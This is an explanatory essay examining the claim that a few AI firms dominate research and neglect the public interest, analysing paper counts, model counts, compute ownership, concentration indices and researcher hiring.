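# The concentration of AI research in a few firms, and whether it misrepresents the public interest

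## The argument in outline and where it came from

A few large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems and have a large influence on AI research. Critics argue that this concentration distorts the field because the firms employ people from a narrow part of the population and answer to investors, and so work on different problems from the ones the wider public needs solved. The argument comes up when governments decide whether to buy computing power for universities and when people press companies to change whom they hire. It consists of several claims, which different authors made in different years and on very different evidence.

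### What researchers count when they count AI research

AI research means building systems that recognise images, translate text or write programs, and studying how those systems behave and affect people. Studies of who does this research usually count papers at the leading conferences, because the research itself is harder to measure. In most sciences, careers depend on journal articles, but computer scientists present their main results at yearly conferences. Universities weigh those papers in tenure decisions, and the field largely decides at these conferences which problems deserve attention. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) based *The De-democratization of AI* on 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of which cover AI. They listed the exclusion of work published elsewhere as a limitation.

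Some important AI research never reaches a conference. Researchers often post a paper online as a preprint, before reviewers have approved it or without ever seeking their approval, and companies do too. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) points out that Meta described its LLaMA language model in a preprint and OpenAI described ChatGPT on its own website. A firm's share of conference papers can therefore fall while its influence grows. AI research also moves quickly into products. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the example of the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that companies almost immediately built into their own models. These are reasons to count models as well as papers when measuring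 a firm's influence.

Researchers assign a paper to a company or a university by its authors' affiliations, the institutions listed beside their names. A paper counts as industry-affiliated if at least one author lists a company, even if the other nine are professors. This rule also works poorly for people with two employers, who are common in AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, belonged to both New York University and Facebook when Ahmed and Wahed wrote. As a check, they tried a finer count that splits each paper equally among its authors, then splits each author's share equally among that author's affiliations. If LeCun writes a paper with one colleague who works only at Google, the simple rule credits one whole paper to the university and one to the technology firms. The finer count gives the university 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the paper and the firms 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4.

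An industry-funded paper is one whose acknowledgements name a company as a funder, wherever the authors work. A paper by a professor with a Google grant can therefore be industry-funded without being industry-affiliated. Gnewuch and Ruas use this definition and treat their count as a lower bound, because authors sometimes forget to disclose funding and companies also give access to models, data and computing time. "Big Tech" ordinarily means the very largest technology companies, but Ahmed and Wahed put 46 firms from the Fortune Global 500 in their group of large technology firms, while Gnewuch and Ruas matched funders against a list of 216 company names.

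The number of citations a paper receives, meaning references to it in other papers, is a rough measure of its influence. Researchers cite a paper because it convinced them, because they want to refute it, or because they used a tool it describes, as with Meta's paper on PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

Deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI systems, uses neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Training a network means repeatedly running examples through it and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. With billions of numbers, this takes an enormous amount of computing power, which the field calls "compute". Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that had mostly been used for video games and animation, turned out to suit the job. Much of the field learned this in 2012, when AlexNet, a network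 trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet picture-labelling contest with results that few had expected. Access to compute then began to determine who could compete. Ahmed and Wahed coined the term "compute divide" for the resulting gap between large firms and less wealthy universities.

### How two claims became one

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, wrote that large AI systems came "almost exclusively" from a handful of technology companies and a small set of elite university laboratories. In the West, they added, these places tended to be extremely white, affluent, technically oriented and male. The report came out of a year-long pilot study at the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, for which the three reviewed existing literature. Their sentence has a single footnote, which leads to an opinion article that Crawford had written for the New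 York Times in 2016. Elsewhere in the report they did collect figures on gender and race in AI firms, so the part about staff has some support. For the part about concentration they measured nothing. (Whittaker also gave Google as an affiliation and Crawford gave Microsoft. The usual counting rule would make this an industry-affiliated report, which is a fair warning against reading an author's sympathies off an affiliation.)

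They wrote about discrimination in the workplaces and in the systems built there. But they also wrote that the diversity problem affects which products companies build, whom the products serve and who benefits, which is an early form of the later argument about the public interest. They supported this claim with cases of biased systems, but did not study how firms choose what to work on.

The other source later authors rely on is *No computation without representation*, in which Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) urged researchers who study fairness in algorithms to make the diversity of computing a core priority. They looked at 57 experiments in papers from two 2019 conferences on fairness and AI ethics, and found that 44 dealt with race or gender. They compared this with the small numbers of women and of Black and Latino people among computing students and technology staff. They also reviewed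 known failures and suggested that more diverse teams would have avoided them.

One of those failures was a commercial health-care algorithm that affected millions of people. It scored patients by their expected costs, as a stand-in for their health, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Kuhlman and colleagues commented that a diverse team "may have identified this issue" at the design stage. That is possible, but they did not compare teams. Their closest evidence was a survey in which machine-learning practitioners attributed their blind spots partly to a lack of diverse perspectives in their own teams, along with studies from other fields, such as work on hospital staff and patient care.

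Eight months later Ahmed and Wahed supplied the measurement that West and colleagues lacked. They found that large technology firms and top universities had gained ground at AI conferences since 2012 while lower-ranked universities had lost it. Their data don't include authors' gender, race or class. The closest measure is a count of papers from historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions, which covers only universities. For the staff of firms they cited West and colleagues, whom they read as arguing that AI firms are less diverse than academia, and they cited both earlier works on why diversity matters. From this they concluded that a small number of organisations "less diverse than the broader population" increasingly shape modern AI. They acknowledged that researchers "still do not have any concrete evidence" of how industry's larger presence will affect the future of the field.

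By December 2025 that caution had lessened. Gnewuch and Ruas, whose own data cover who funds and who cites AI papers, wrote that there is evidence that these companies "may not reflect the interests of the broader population". They cited Kuhlman and colleagues and West and colleagues (references 10 and 11 in their list).

Neither source shows that these firms fail to reflect the public's interests. Both document that the people in computing differ from the population in gender and race, but they don't measure what firms research, what the public needs, or how far apart the two are. Between 2019 and 2025, the claim changed from saying that these firms do not resemble the population to saying that they do not reflect its interests. Inferring the second claim from the first requires evidence that people's backgrounds shape which problems they choose, and the two references offer only suggestions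 and examples. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite both references for a remark about "the limited diversity of companies", which could mean that there are few companies or that their staffs are not diverse. The surrounding text is about a few companies with growing influence, which suggests the first reading, but the references support only the second.

The claim may still be true even though it has passed from paper to paper for six years, and other studies address it more directly than these two do. But the phrase "evidence exists" is not in itself a reason to believe it.

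### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. A few firms do, or steer, much of the AI research that matters.
2. The people who work in those firms come from a narrow part of the population.
3. Who does the research, or who pays for it, changes which problems researchers choose.
4. The resulting choice of problems departs from the public interest.
5. Some populations therefore gain much less from AI research than others.

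The first two premises can be checked by counting, though the result depends a good deal on what one counts. By 2024, industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models, according to the AI Index, a yearly statistical report cited in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a field could be 90 percent industrial and still be spread over a thousand firms, so premise 1 needs more than a comparison of companies with universities.

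Premise 3 is a causal claim about research direction, meaning which problems and methods a field works on, not how fast it advances. Firms might speed the field up greatly while narrowing it. Premise 4 requires a standard for the public interest, which counting papers cannot provide. Premise 5 is about distribution, and either it or premise 4 could be true without the other. Research might serve the public well overall but leave some groups far behind, or it might neglect everyone about equally.

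Concentration could also do harm even if most of this list did not hold. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites Ahmed and Wahed to support the worry that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge firms' claims about their most advanced systems. That worry would remain even if the firms' employees were fully representative of humanity and worked on the right problems, so evidence for it is not evidence that firms choose the wrong problems.

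### Two routes through the third premise

Premise 3 uses "or" to join two different mechanisms. One is staffing, where firms neglect public needs because of who works in them. People tend to notice problems they have met in their own lives, so a team in which nobody has met a given problem is less likely to propose working on it, or to notice it when a product goes wrong.

In the profit version of the argument, firms neglect public needs because they exist to make money, regardless of who works in them. Research on a problem earns little if the people who suffer from it cannot pay, so managers fund other work. Gnewuch and Ruas compare AI firms to drug companies, whose investments can neglect the needs of poorer people, though they grant that commercial incentives can also align with the public interest. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* applies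 the same reasoning to AI safety. It argues that the profit motive and the pressure of quarterly earnings calls lead corporate researchers to concentrate on work done before a system's release, such as testing, and to give less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

Premise 2 supports only the staffing version of the argument, so removing it would not weaken the profit version. This is easy to miss because critics usually present the make-up of the workforce and the pursuit of profit together.

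The routes also need different evidence. A test of the staffing route would compare researchers of different backgrounds who work under the same incentives, to see whether they pick different problems. A test of the profit route would compare similar researchers with different employers, or follow the same people as they move from a university to a firm. Simply comparing company papers with university papers cannot separate the two routes, since companies and universities may differ in both staff and incentives.

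Elite universities are the most useful case for telling the two routes apart. Ahmed and Wahed note that these universities in the United States are less racially diverse than lower-ranked ones and tend to admit students from wealthy families, and West and colleagues named elite laboratories alongside the companies from the start. Moving research from a large firm to a top university should help a good deal if the problem is profit, but rather little if it is staffing.

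Remedies divide in the same way. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) addresses the profit motive. It argues that markets alone are ill-suited to ideas without a direct financial incentive, so the US government should fund a broad range of basic AI research. Brookings recommends public computing for academics and extra money to keep top researchers in universities. An American task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the computing. Brookings separately recommends a more diverse AI workforce, citing West and colleagues on the lack of diversity. The two kinds of remedy may overlap slightly, since a more diverse staff might notice customers a firm had overlooked, but a profit-seeking firm would serve them only if they could pay.

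West and colleagues were themselves wary of hiring as a cure. They concluded that the goal should not be simply to diversify "the privileged class of technical workers" in the hope of greater equity, and they asked for scrutiny of who benefits from AI systems and whether companies should build some of them at all.

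## How concentrated AI research is, by five measures

Companies produced 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024 and 91.6 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Premise 1, that a few firms do or steer much of the AI research that matters, can look obviously false or obviously true depending on which figure one quotes. Researchers have measured concentration in papers, highly cited papers, leading models, records on standard tests, and compute. The results differ on both industry's share of the field and which firms lead it.

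### From counts to concentration

Every count of papers needs a rule for papers shared between organisations. Full counting gives one credit to each organisation named on a paper. Fractional counting, which Ahmed and Wahed tried, splits one credit among the authors. Suppose a small field has one firm and two universities, which publish four papers in a year.

| Paper | Authors | Firm F | University U | University V |
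|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one from F, three from U | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 2 | one from F, three from V | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3 | one from F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | one from U | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional total | | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The firm's name is on three of the four papers, so its share under full counting is 75 percent, more than either university's. Under fractional counting it has 1.5 credits out of 4, or 37.5 percent, which is less than University U's share. If paper 3 were cited far more than the others, a list of the field's most influential work might include only the firm.

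Economists measure how concentrated a field is by combining the shares of its members. The simplest measure is the top-five share, which is the sum of the five largest shares. It does not reflect how unequal those five are. The top-five share is 100 percent whether five firms have 20 percent each or one has 80 percent and the other four have 5 percent each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

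HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Five equal firms score 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, while the lopsided five score 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. The index runs from nearly 0, for a field with very many small members, to 1 for a monopoly. Under the US merger guidelines of 2023, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated. The inverse, 1/HHI, gives the number of equal-sized members that would produce the same score, which is about 1.5 for the lopsided five.

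In the four-paper field, the fractional shares give an HHI of 0.37. If Firm F's authors had worked for three different companies, industry's share would still be 37.5 percent, but the HHI would fall to 0.30. Many published figures on AI research give only industry's share, so they would not show this difference.

Some studies instead use the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among the members of a group from 0 to 1. It can mislead here because a market split equally among only three firms has a Gini of 0. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applied several of these measures to the business ties between AI companies from December 2022 to June 2026. It found that the Gini, the share of the top 10 percent and 1/HHI all trended upward, and concluded that concentration was rising. But 1/HHI rises when HHI falls, so by that measure concentration fell. Many small companies probably joined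 the network while the gap between the largest companies and the typical one widened. According to the paper, measuring shares of revenue instead of counting relationships would probably show more concentration.

### Papers

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in the journal Science in 2023 that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. They tried other definitions of an industry paper and got similar results.

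Broader databases give much smaller shares. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, started from an index of more than 260 million publications in all fields and kept AI papers published in journals or at conferences from 2012 on. They found about 72,000 papers by universities alone, 3,800 by universities and companies together, and 1,500 by companies alone, so companies contributed to about 7 percent. The 11.5 percent in the AI Index comes from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, in which academia produced 68.1 percent and government institutions 12.4 percent. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter. Stanford HAI left out publications with unknown affiliations, and more than half of the authors in Färber and Tampakis's data had no listed affiliation. If company researchers are unusually likely to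 lack a listed affiliation, industry's true share is higher.

Missing data is unlikely to explain a gap between 7 and 38 percent, though. Most of the gap comes from the choice of venue. NeurIPS, one of the most selective and influential AI conferences, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, whereas OpenAlex lists about 258,000 AI publications for 2024. Much of what OpenAlex lists is work that few people in the field will ever read. Conferences do much to set the field's priorities, so the conference figure better indicates who steers research, while the OpenAlex figure better indicates who produces most of it.

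However, the 38 percent figure covers all companies together. Google reported 175 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, which is 3.3 percent of the total and would add only about 0.001 to an HHI. A public university was among the five institutions with the most papers that year, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Illinois AI research among the top five most-published at NeurIPS 2025*. These counts also depend on how shared work is credited. AI World, which mapped the institutions at NeurIPS 2025, counts both employers when an author has a university post and a company one.

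*Whose fairness?* (2026) shows how much such a rule can matter. It covers research on bias in language models, where critics of the large firms would particularly want independent work. When it counted every author's institution, Google came first and Tsinghua University in Beijing second. When it counted only first authors, who usually do most of the work on a paper, universities were more often in the lead. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.59 across 703 institutions to 0.39 across 369, but the two figures cover different groups of institutions, so the size of the drop means little. The change in ranking, however, suggests that company researchers joined many projects that academics had started. If so, a firm's name on a paper is weak evidence that the firm chose the topic.

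### Most-cited papers

If most papers have little influence, it makes sense to look only at the influential ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did this when it examined whether company laboratories dominate machine learning research as much as they dominate news about it. Its brief dates from when AlphaGo, Siri and Alexa were the familiar examples of AI. Nearly all the major laboratories published far fewer papers than universities but collected more citations. However, papers written only by university authors had made up a stable majority of each year's 100 most cited since 2010, and most of the company papers in that group had university co-authors.

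These findings are compatible. If companies wrote 5 percent of all papers and 30 percent of the top hundred, their share of the top hundred would be six times their share of all papers, and universities would still have written most of the top hundred. CSET's result refutes the idea that influential work comes almost exclusively from companies, but it isn't evidence against the claim that companies have far more influence than their number of papers would suggest.

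The AI Index's newer figures look even worse for industry. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI publications fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. But Google alone has seven papers on the 2024 list and Microsoft has five, so the industry figure must leave out at least some of the papers that companies wrote with universities or other partners. Counting every paper with a company author would give companies a larger share. Citations also take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list may still change. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but it may be partly a shift from papers by companies alone to joint papers.

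### Leading models and benchmark records

Industry's lead is clearest in the models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's three-year average share of the ten largest AI models, measured by number of adjustable parameters, rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Nobody can now extend that series directly, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most resource-intensive models.

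The AI Index instead uses a list of notable models that the research organisation Epoch AI selects by hand, for reasons such as a technical advance, historical significance or many citations. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from companies and universities working together, one from academia alone and two from elsewhere. OpenAI had 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and Elon Musk's xAI 5. The top five companies made 54 of the 95 models, or 57 percent.

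The HHI is about 0.09, equivalent to roughly eleven organisations of equal size. This is approximate because the published chart covers only twenty organisations and appears to count joint models once for each partner. Industry builds over 90 percent of the models, but on this index model-building is well short of what American regulators call highly concentrated. Concentration is higher within the United States, which produced 50 of the 95 models. If all the models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI count as American, these four firms made 43 of the 50, and the HHI for the country is about 0.24.

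Counting models also gives a minor release the same weight as a flagship system. Weighting the count by users or revenue would probably increase the leading firms' share.

Records on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, are another way to identify the best models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson looked at 20 benchmarks in areas such as image recognition, translation and robotics. Industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020 on. In sentiment analysis, judging the emotional tone of a text, academia led 77 percent of the time until 2017 and then lost the lead completely.

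This measure exaggerates industry's dominance because it credits joint work to industry and counts only first place. A university whose model trails by a tenth of a point gets zero, the same as one that never entered. Yet the record can mean little. According to the AI Index, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. The Allen Institute has only one model on the 2025 list.

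### Compute

The world had AI chips equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, by the AI Index's latest count. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. If the other four firms split the rest of the 71 percent equally, at 11.5 percent each, the five contribute 0.25² + 4 × 0.115², or about 0.115, to the HHI. Any unequal split would raise that figure. Compute is therefore probably more concentrated than the making of notable models, at least worldwide.

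These are estimates, since the companies don't publish inventories of their chips. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them and checks the result against each firm's capital spending. The data don't cover all chip owners, and if the missing ones are mostly small, 71 percent is too high. But chip ownership would still be highly concentrated if the figure were a few points lower.

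A harder problem is that chip ownership does not show who does research with the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google's computing capacity serves its research laboratory DeepMind, the rest of the company and outside cloud customers. When a university rents machines from Amazon for research, that compute is counted as Amazon's. OpenAI and Anthropic, first and fourth in the 2025 model count, are not among the five large owners. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that most AI compute probably did not go to the top laboratories, though their share could become much larger within a few years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a newer effort to estimate how much compute five leading developers use, and for what. Compute use is a more useful measure for premise 1 than ownership, which shows a different kind of power, the ability to cut off or favour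 other researchers.

Concentration is even greater further up the supply chain. Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Relying on one manufacturer makes the supply fragile, but it gives TSMC little control over what AI researchers study.

### Which few firms

People who speak of "a few firms" tend to assume everyone means the same ones. The five leading companies on four of these measures are listed below. CSET supplied the ranking by publications, Stanford HAI the rankings by models, and Epoch AI the list of chip owners.

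| Measure | Five leading companies |
|---|---|
| AI publications | Microsoft, Google, IBM, Facebook (now Meta), Samsung |
| Notable models, 2014–2025 | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Notable models, 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic, xAI |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle (alphabetical) |

Twelve companies fill the twenty places, and only Google appears in every row. Microsoft ranks fourth over the whole period from 2014 but is not among the twenty organisations in the 2025 chart. So the group of top model-builders is small, but its membership changes quickly.

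*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared individual companies over a longer period, using 66,175 publications from 2010 to mid-2023 and estimates of the largest training runs. Google's laboratories led in training compute for much of the 2010s, but OpenAI, which started in 2015, overtook them. By 2023, only two years after its founding, Anthropic had the third-largest training run on record. Newcomers could evidently join the leaders, but they needed a great deal of money, and OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft.

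They also traced where the techniques behind large language models came from. For the ten largest models with public documentation, they recorded which known innovations each used and which organisation had introduced them. Google's innovations appeared most often, even without counting DeepMind's, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often. Google, OpenAI and Meta introduced most of the innovations on the list. This is better evidence of steering than any count of papers, because it shows researchers building on what particular firms invented. However, the list came from a survey of language models, which are what the large firms build, so a list of advances in robotics or medical imaging might look quite different.

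Measured concentration also depends on what counts as one firm. Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from the rest of Google because it had long operated independently, while Stanford HAI counts them together. Combining two laboratories with 10 percent shares doubles their contribution to an HHI, from 0.02 to 0.04.

For *The Over-Concentration of Innovation and Firm-Specific Knowledge*, Jácome de Moura, dos Santos Junior, Porto-Bellini and colleagues (2024) processed thousands of conference papers from 2013 to 2022. They found a significant difference between companies they called ordinary investors and a separate top cluster of "outlier" investors. They also found strong collaboration between the leading companies and universities, which they count as part of the same concentration.

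Premise 1 is well supported if the research that matters is the building of large general-purpose models and "a few" means perhaps ten organisations. It has much less support as a claim about published research, where companies as a whole are a minority and even Google's share is small. Critics who generalise from the model figures to all AI research assume, without saying so, that the models are what counts. That assumption is defensible, but they should state it.

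### Research that firms do not publish

Paper counts include only published work, and firms may discover a good deal more than they publish. Cottier and colleagues retrieved so little of OpenAI's work from the OpenAlex catalogue that they had to find and label 82 more works by hand. The catalogue alone would have made OpenAI look like a minor player, even though it was one of the three most important companies in the field by their other measures.

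Secrecy has since increased. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code (the program that produces the model from its data). In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it open source for four. They most often released models through a remote interface, which lets people send requests to a model without seeing how it works.

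Industry's share of highly cited papers fell in the same years that its share of notable models grew. A plausible explanation is that firms kept making discoveries but stopped publishing them. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the citation lists are recent and the number of academic papers has grown. Firms have the strongest reason to withhold the results that would most help their competitors, so the missing papers are unlikely to be a random sample. If so, publication counts understate how much of the field's knowledge the firms hold.

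Publication counts don't necessarily understate the firms' influence on other researchers. Google's paper on the Transformer changed what thousands of people worked on because they could read it. A technique that stays inside a company can improve its products, but outsiders can't build on it until someone leaks or rediscovers it. A firm that stops publishing may therefore do a larger share of the important research while having less influence on what other researchers do.

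### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An internal AI model produced all the manuscripts, which report progress on 372 problems in mathematics and related subjects.

This release hardly affects the usual measures. It involved no conference, and a database that selects papers on AI might leave the manuscripts out because they are about mathematics. They had no citations on the day they appeared. The model would add at most one entry to a list of notable models, and the chips it ran on are already counted in somebody's total.

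If one counts the 722 manuscripts, their significance depends on what they are compared with. They are more than four times as numerous as Google's 175 papers at NeurIPS 2025, and would make up 12 percent of that conference's programme if added to it. They equal 0.3 percent of the 258,000 AI publications of 2024. Counting the 372 problems instead would roughly halve each of these figures.

Some manuscripts also depend on others, and those that share an argument shouldn't count as fully separate discoveries. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It revised 14 more, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were further errors.

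Computer-checked proofs are a stricter unit to count. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had such code. But having code doesn't mean that a paper's main result has been verified. For about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon. One manuscript, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the computer check doesn't cover the conjecture itself. OpenAI had described the material only as code that goes with the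 papers.

Paper counts were useful partly because papers took people a long time to write, so an organisation's total was a rough guide to how much research its staff did. When one model can produce hundreds of manuscripts, the total depends more on compute and on how many problems the company chooses to try. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Whoever chooses the problems has a great deal of influence over the direction of research. Mathematicians outside the company can read and check the results, but they can't give the model their own problems because it is closed.

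## Why large firms pulled ahead of most universities

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, took six days to train on two GPUs (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, *Ten Years after ImageNet*, 2022). Its creators worked at the University of Toronto, and many other university laboratories could have afforded the same equipment. By 2021, according to Brookings, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. The usual explanation is that deep learning depends on compute, data and trained researchers, and large firms can pay for more of all three.

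### Compute, data and people

Size here means the number of parameters, a rough stand-in for compute. Leading developers now withhold that number for many models, so newer figures describe equipment instead. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs is more than AlexNet needed, but the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, or growing about fivefold a year.

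Cost can rule out whole projects. Ahmed and Wahed give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Training it cost an estimated $35 million, while the world's largest robotics laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon University, had an annual budget of $90 million.

Firms with popular products collect data by running them. Brookings cites WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Search queries and clicks are a better example, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. Universities have no comparable source of data, but they do have shared datasets. ImageNet, with more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures, was open to every team in the contest.

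Ahmed and Wahed argue that trained people matter more in deep learning than in most of computer science, because researchers have a limited understanding of why the methods work. Much of the know-how is unwritten, so organisations have to hire people who have it. Compute helps firms do this, because a researcher who lacks the compute to run an experiment at a university has a reason besides salary to join a firm that has it.

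### Where the researchers went

The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. Life-science companies recruited roughly 30 to 40 percent of their field's PhDs over the same period, according to Brookings. Stanford HAI has newer figures for the United States and Canada.

| Year | New AI PhDs to industry | To academia | Industry's share |
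|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

These shares leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Including them lowers the 2024 figure to about 63 percent.

Universities hired slightly more new AI PhDs in 2022 than in 2010, while firms hired nearly four times as many as they had in 2010. Firms took almost all of the growth, which seems milder than the drain on universities that the percentages suggest. Since 2022, firms' hiring has barely changed and universities' has nearly doubled. Stanford HAI's online summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), credits academia with all of that later growth, but by the counts academia hired 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

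It may be too early to conclude, as Stanford HAI does, that this challenges the story of a "brain drain". The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey behind these figures, has already published results for 2025, though they cover all computing PhDs and not just those in AI. Industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* bases this trend on 63 departments that answered every year, because changes in who responds can create trends that aren't real. Even so, responding US departments didn't know what had become of 578 of their 2,093 graduates in 2025.

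Counting researchers also gives each one equal weight, though firms clearly value some more than others. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. As the gap widened, researchers increasingly moved to large firms, and those who moved then published fewer papers and filed more patents.

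*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm in the next one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, which suggests that firms use conferences to find researchers to hire. The effect was stronger for men, whereas women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track post.

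Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year because researchers publish less after joining top firms. That is less than half a percent of all AI publications, but equivalent to about a fifth of the NeurIPS 2025 programme. The NeurIPS comparison seems better because top firms disproportionately hire researchers who get papers into leading conferences.

### Estimating the effect of deep learning

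Firms' share of AI conference papers might have risen even without deep learning. To measure deep learning's effect, Ahmed and Wahed needed to estimate what that share would have been if it had never taken off.

Ahmed and Wahed counted the papers at 57 conferences each year from 2000 to 2019 that had at least one author from a given group of organisations. They treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment. Hardly anyone expected it, so organisations can't have changed their research in advance to benefit from it. It had its full effect on the ten AI conferences and much less effect on the other 47, which were in fields such as mobile computing and algorithms.

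Ahmed and Wahed used a generalised synthetic control to predict how firms' papers at AI conferences would have grown without the shock. They did not simply compare growth at AI and non-AI conferences because they could not confirm that the two would have followed parallel trends without it. They first estimated hidden trends that the 47 non-AI conferences shared, which might include a general boom in corporate research. They then used the years before 2012 to estimate how strongly each AI conference responded to each trend. If firms' papers at one AI conference had risen by three whenever a shared trend rose by two, the prediction for later years keeps that ratio.

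They also adjusted for the size of each conference and how much the group usually participated in it. This gave them a predicted number of papers for every AI conference and year. The estimated effect is the actual number minus the prediction, averaged over the ten conferences and the years from 2012 to 2019.

The table gives the estimates in papers per conference per year. It groups universities by their place in the 2018 QS World University Rankings, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

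| Group | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

(At one point the text of the study gives the loss for universities ranked 201–300 as 8 papers, but the results table and the introduction both put it at about 14.)

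A negative number means that a group published less than predicted, not less than before. Ahmed and Wahed describe the loss of 5.6 papers as about 25 percent, but they divide by the group's average across all 57 conferences since 2000. AI conferences had grown unusually large by the late 2010s, so the percentage loss at those conferences was probably smaller. The averages also don't show that the technology firms gained little before 2014 but by 2019 were publishing around 180 more papers per conference than predicted.

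Fractional counting roughly halves the gains of large technology firms and elite universities because they wrote many of the extra papers together. Large technology firms and top-50 universities co-wrote 20.7 more papers per conference per year, which accounts for about half of each group's gain. Firms alone wrote only 8.2 more. The divide in these data is therefore mainly between technology firms and elite universities that work together and most other universities. Even universities ranked 51–200 lost ground on the fractional count.

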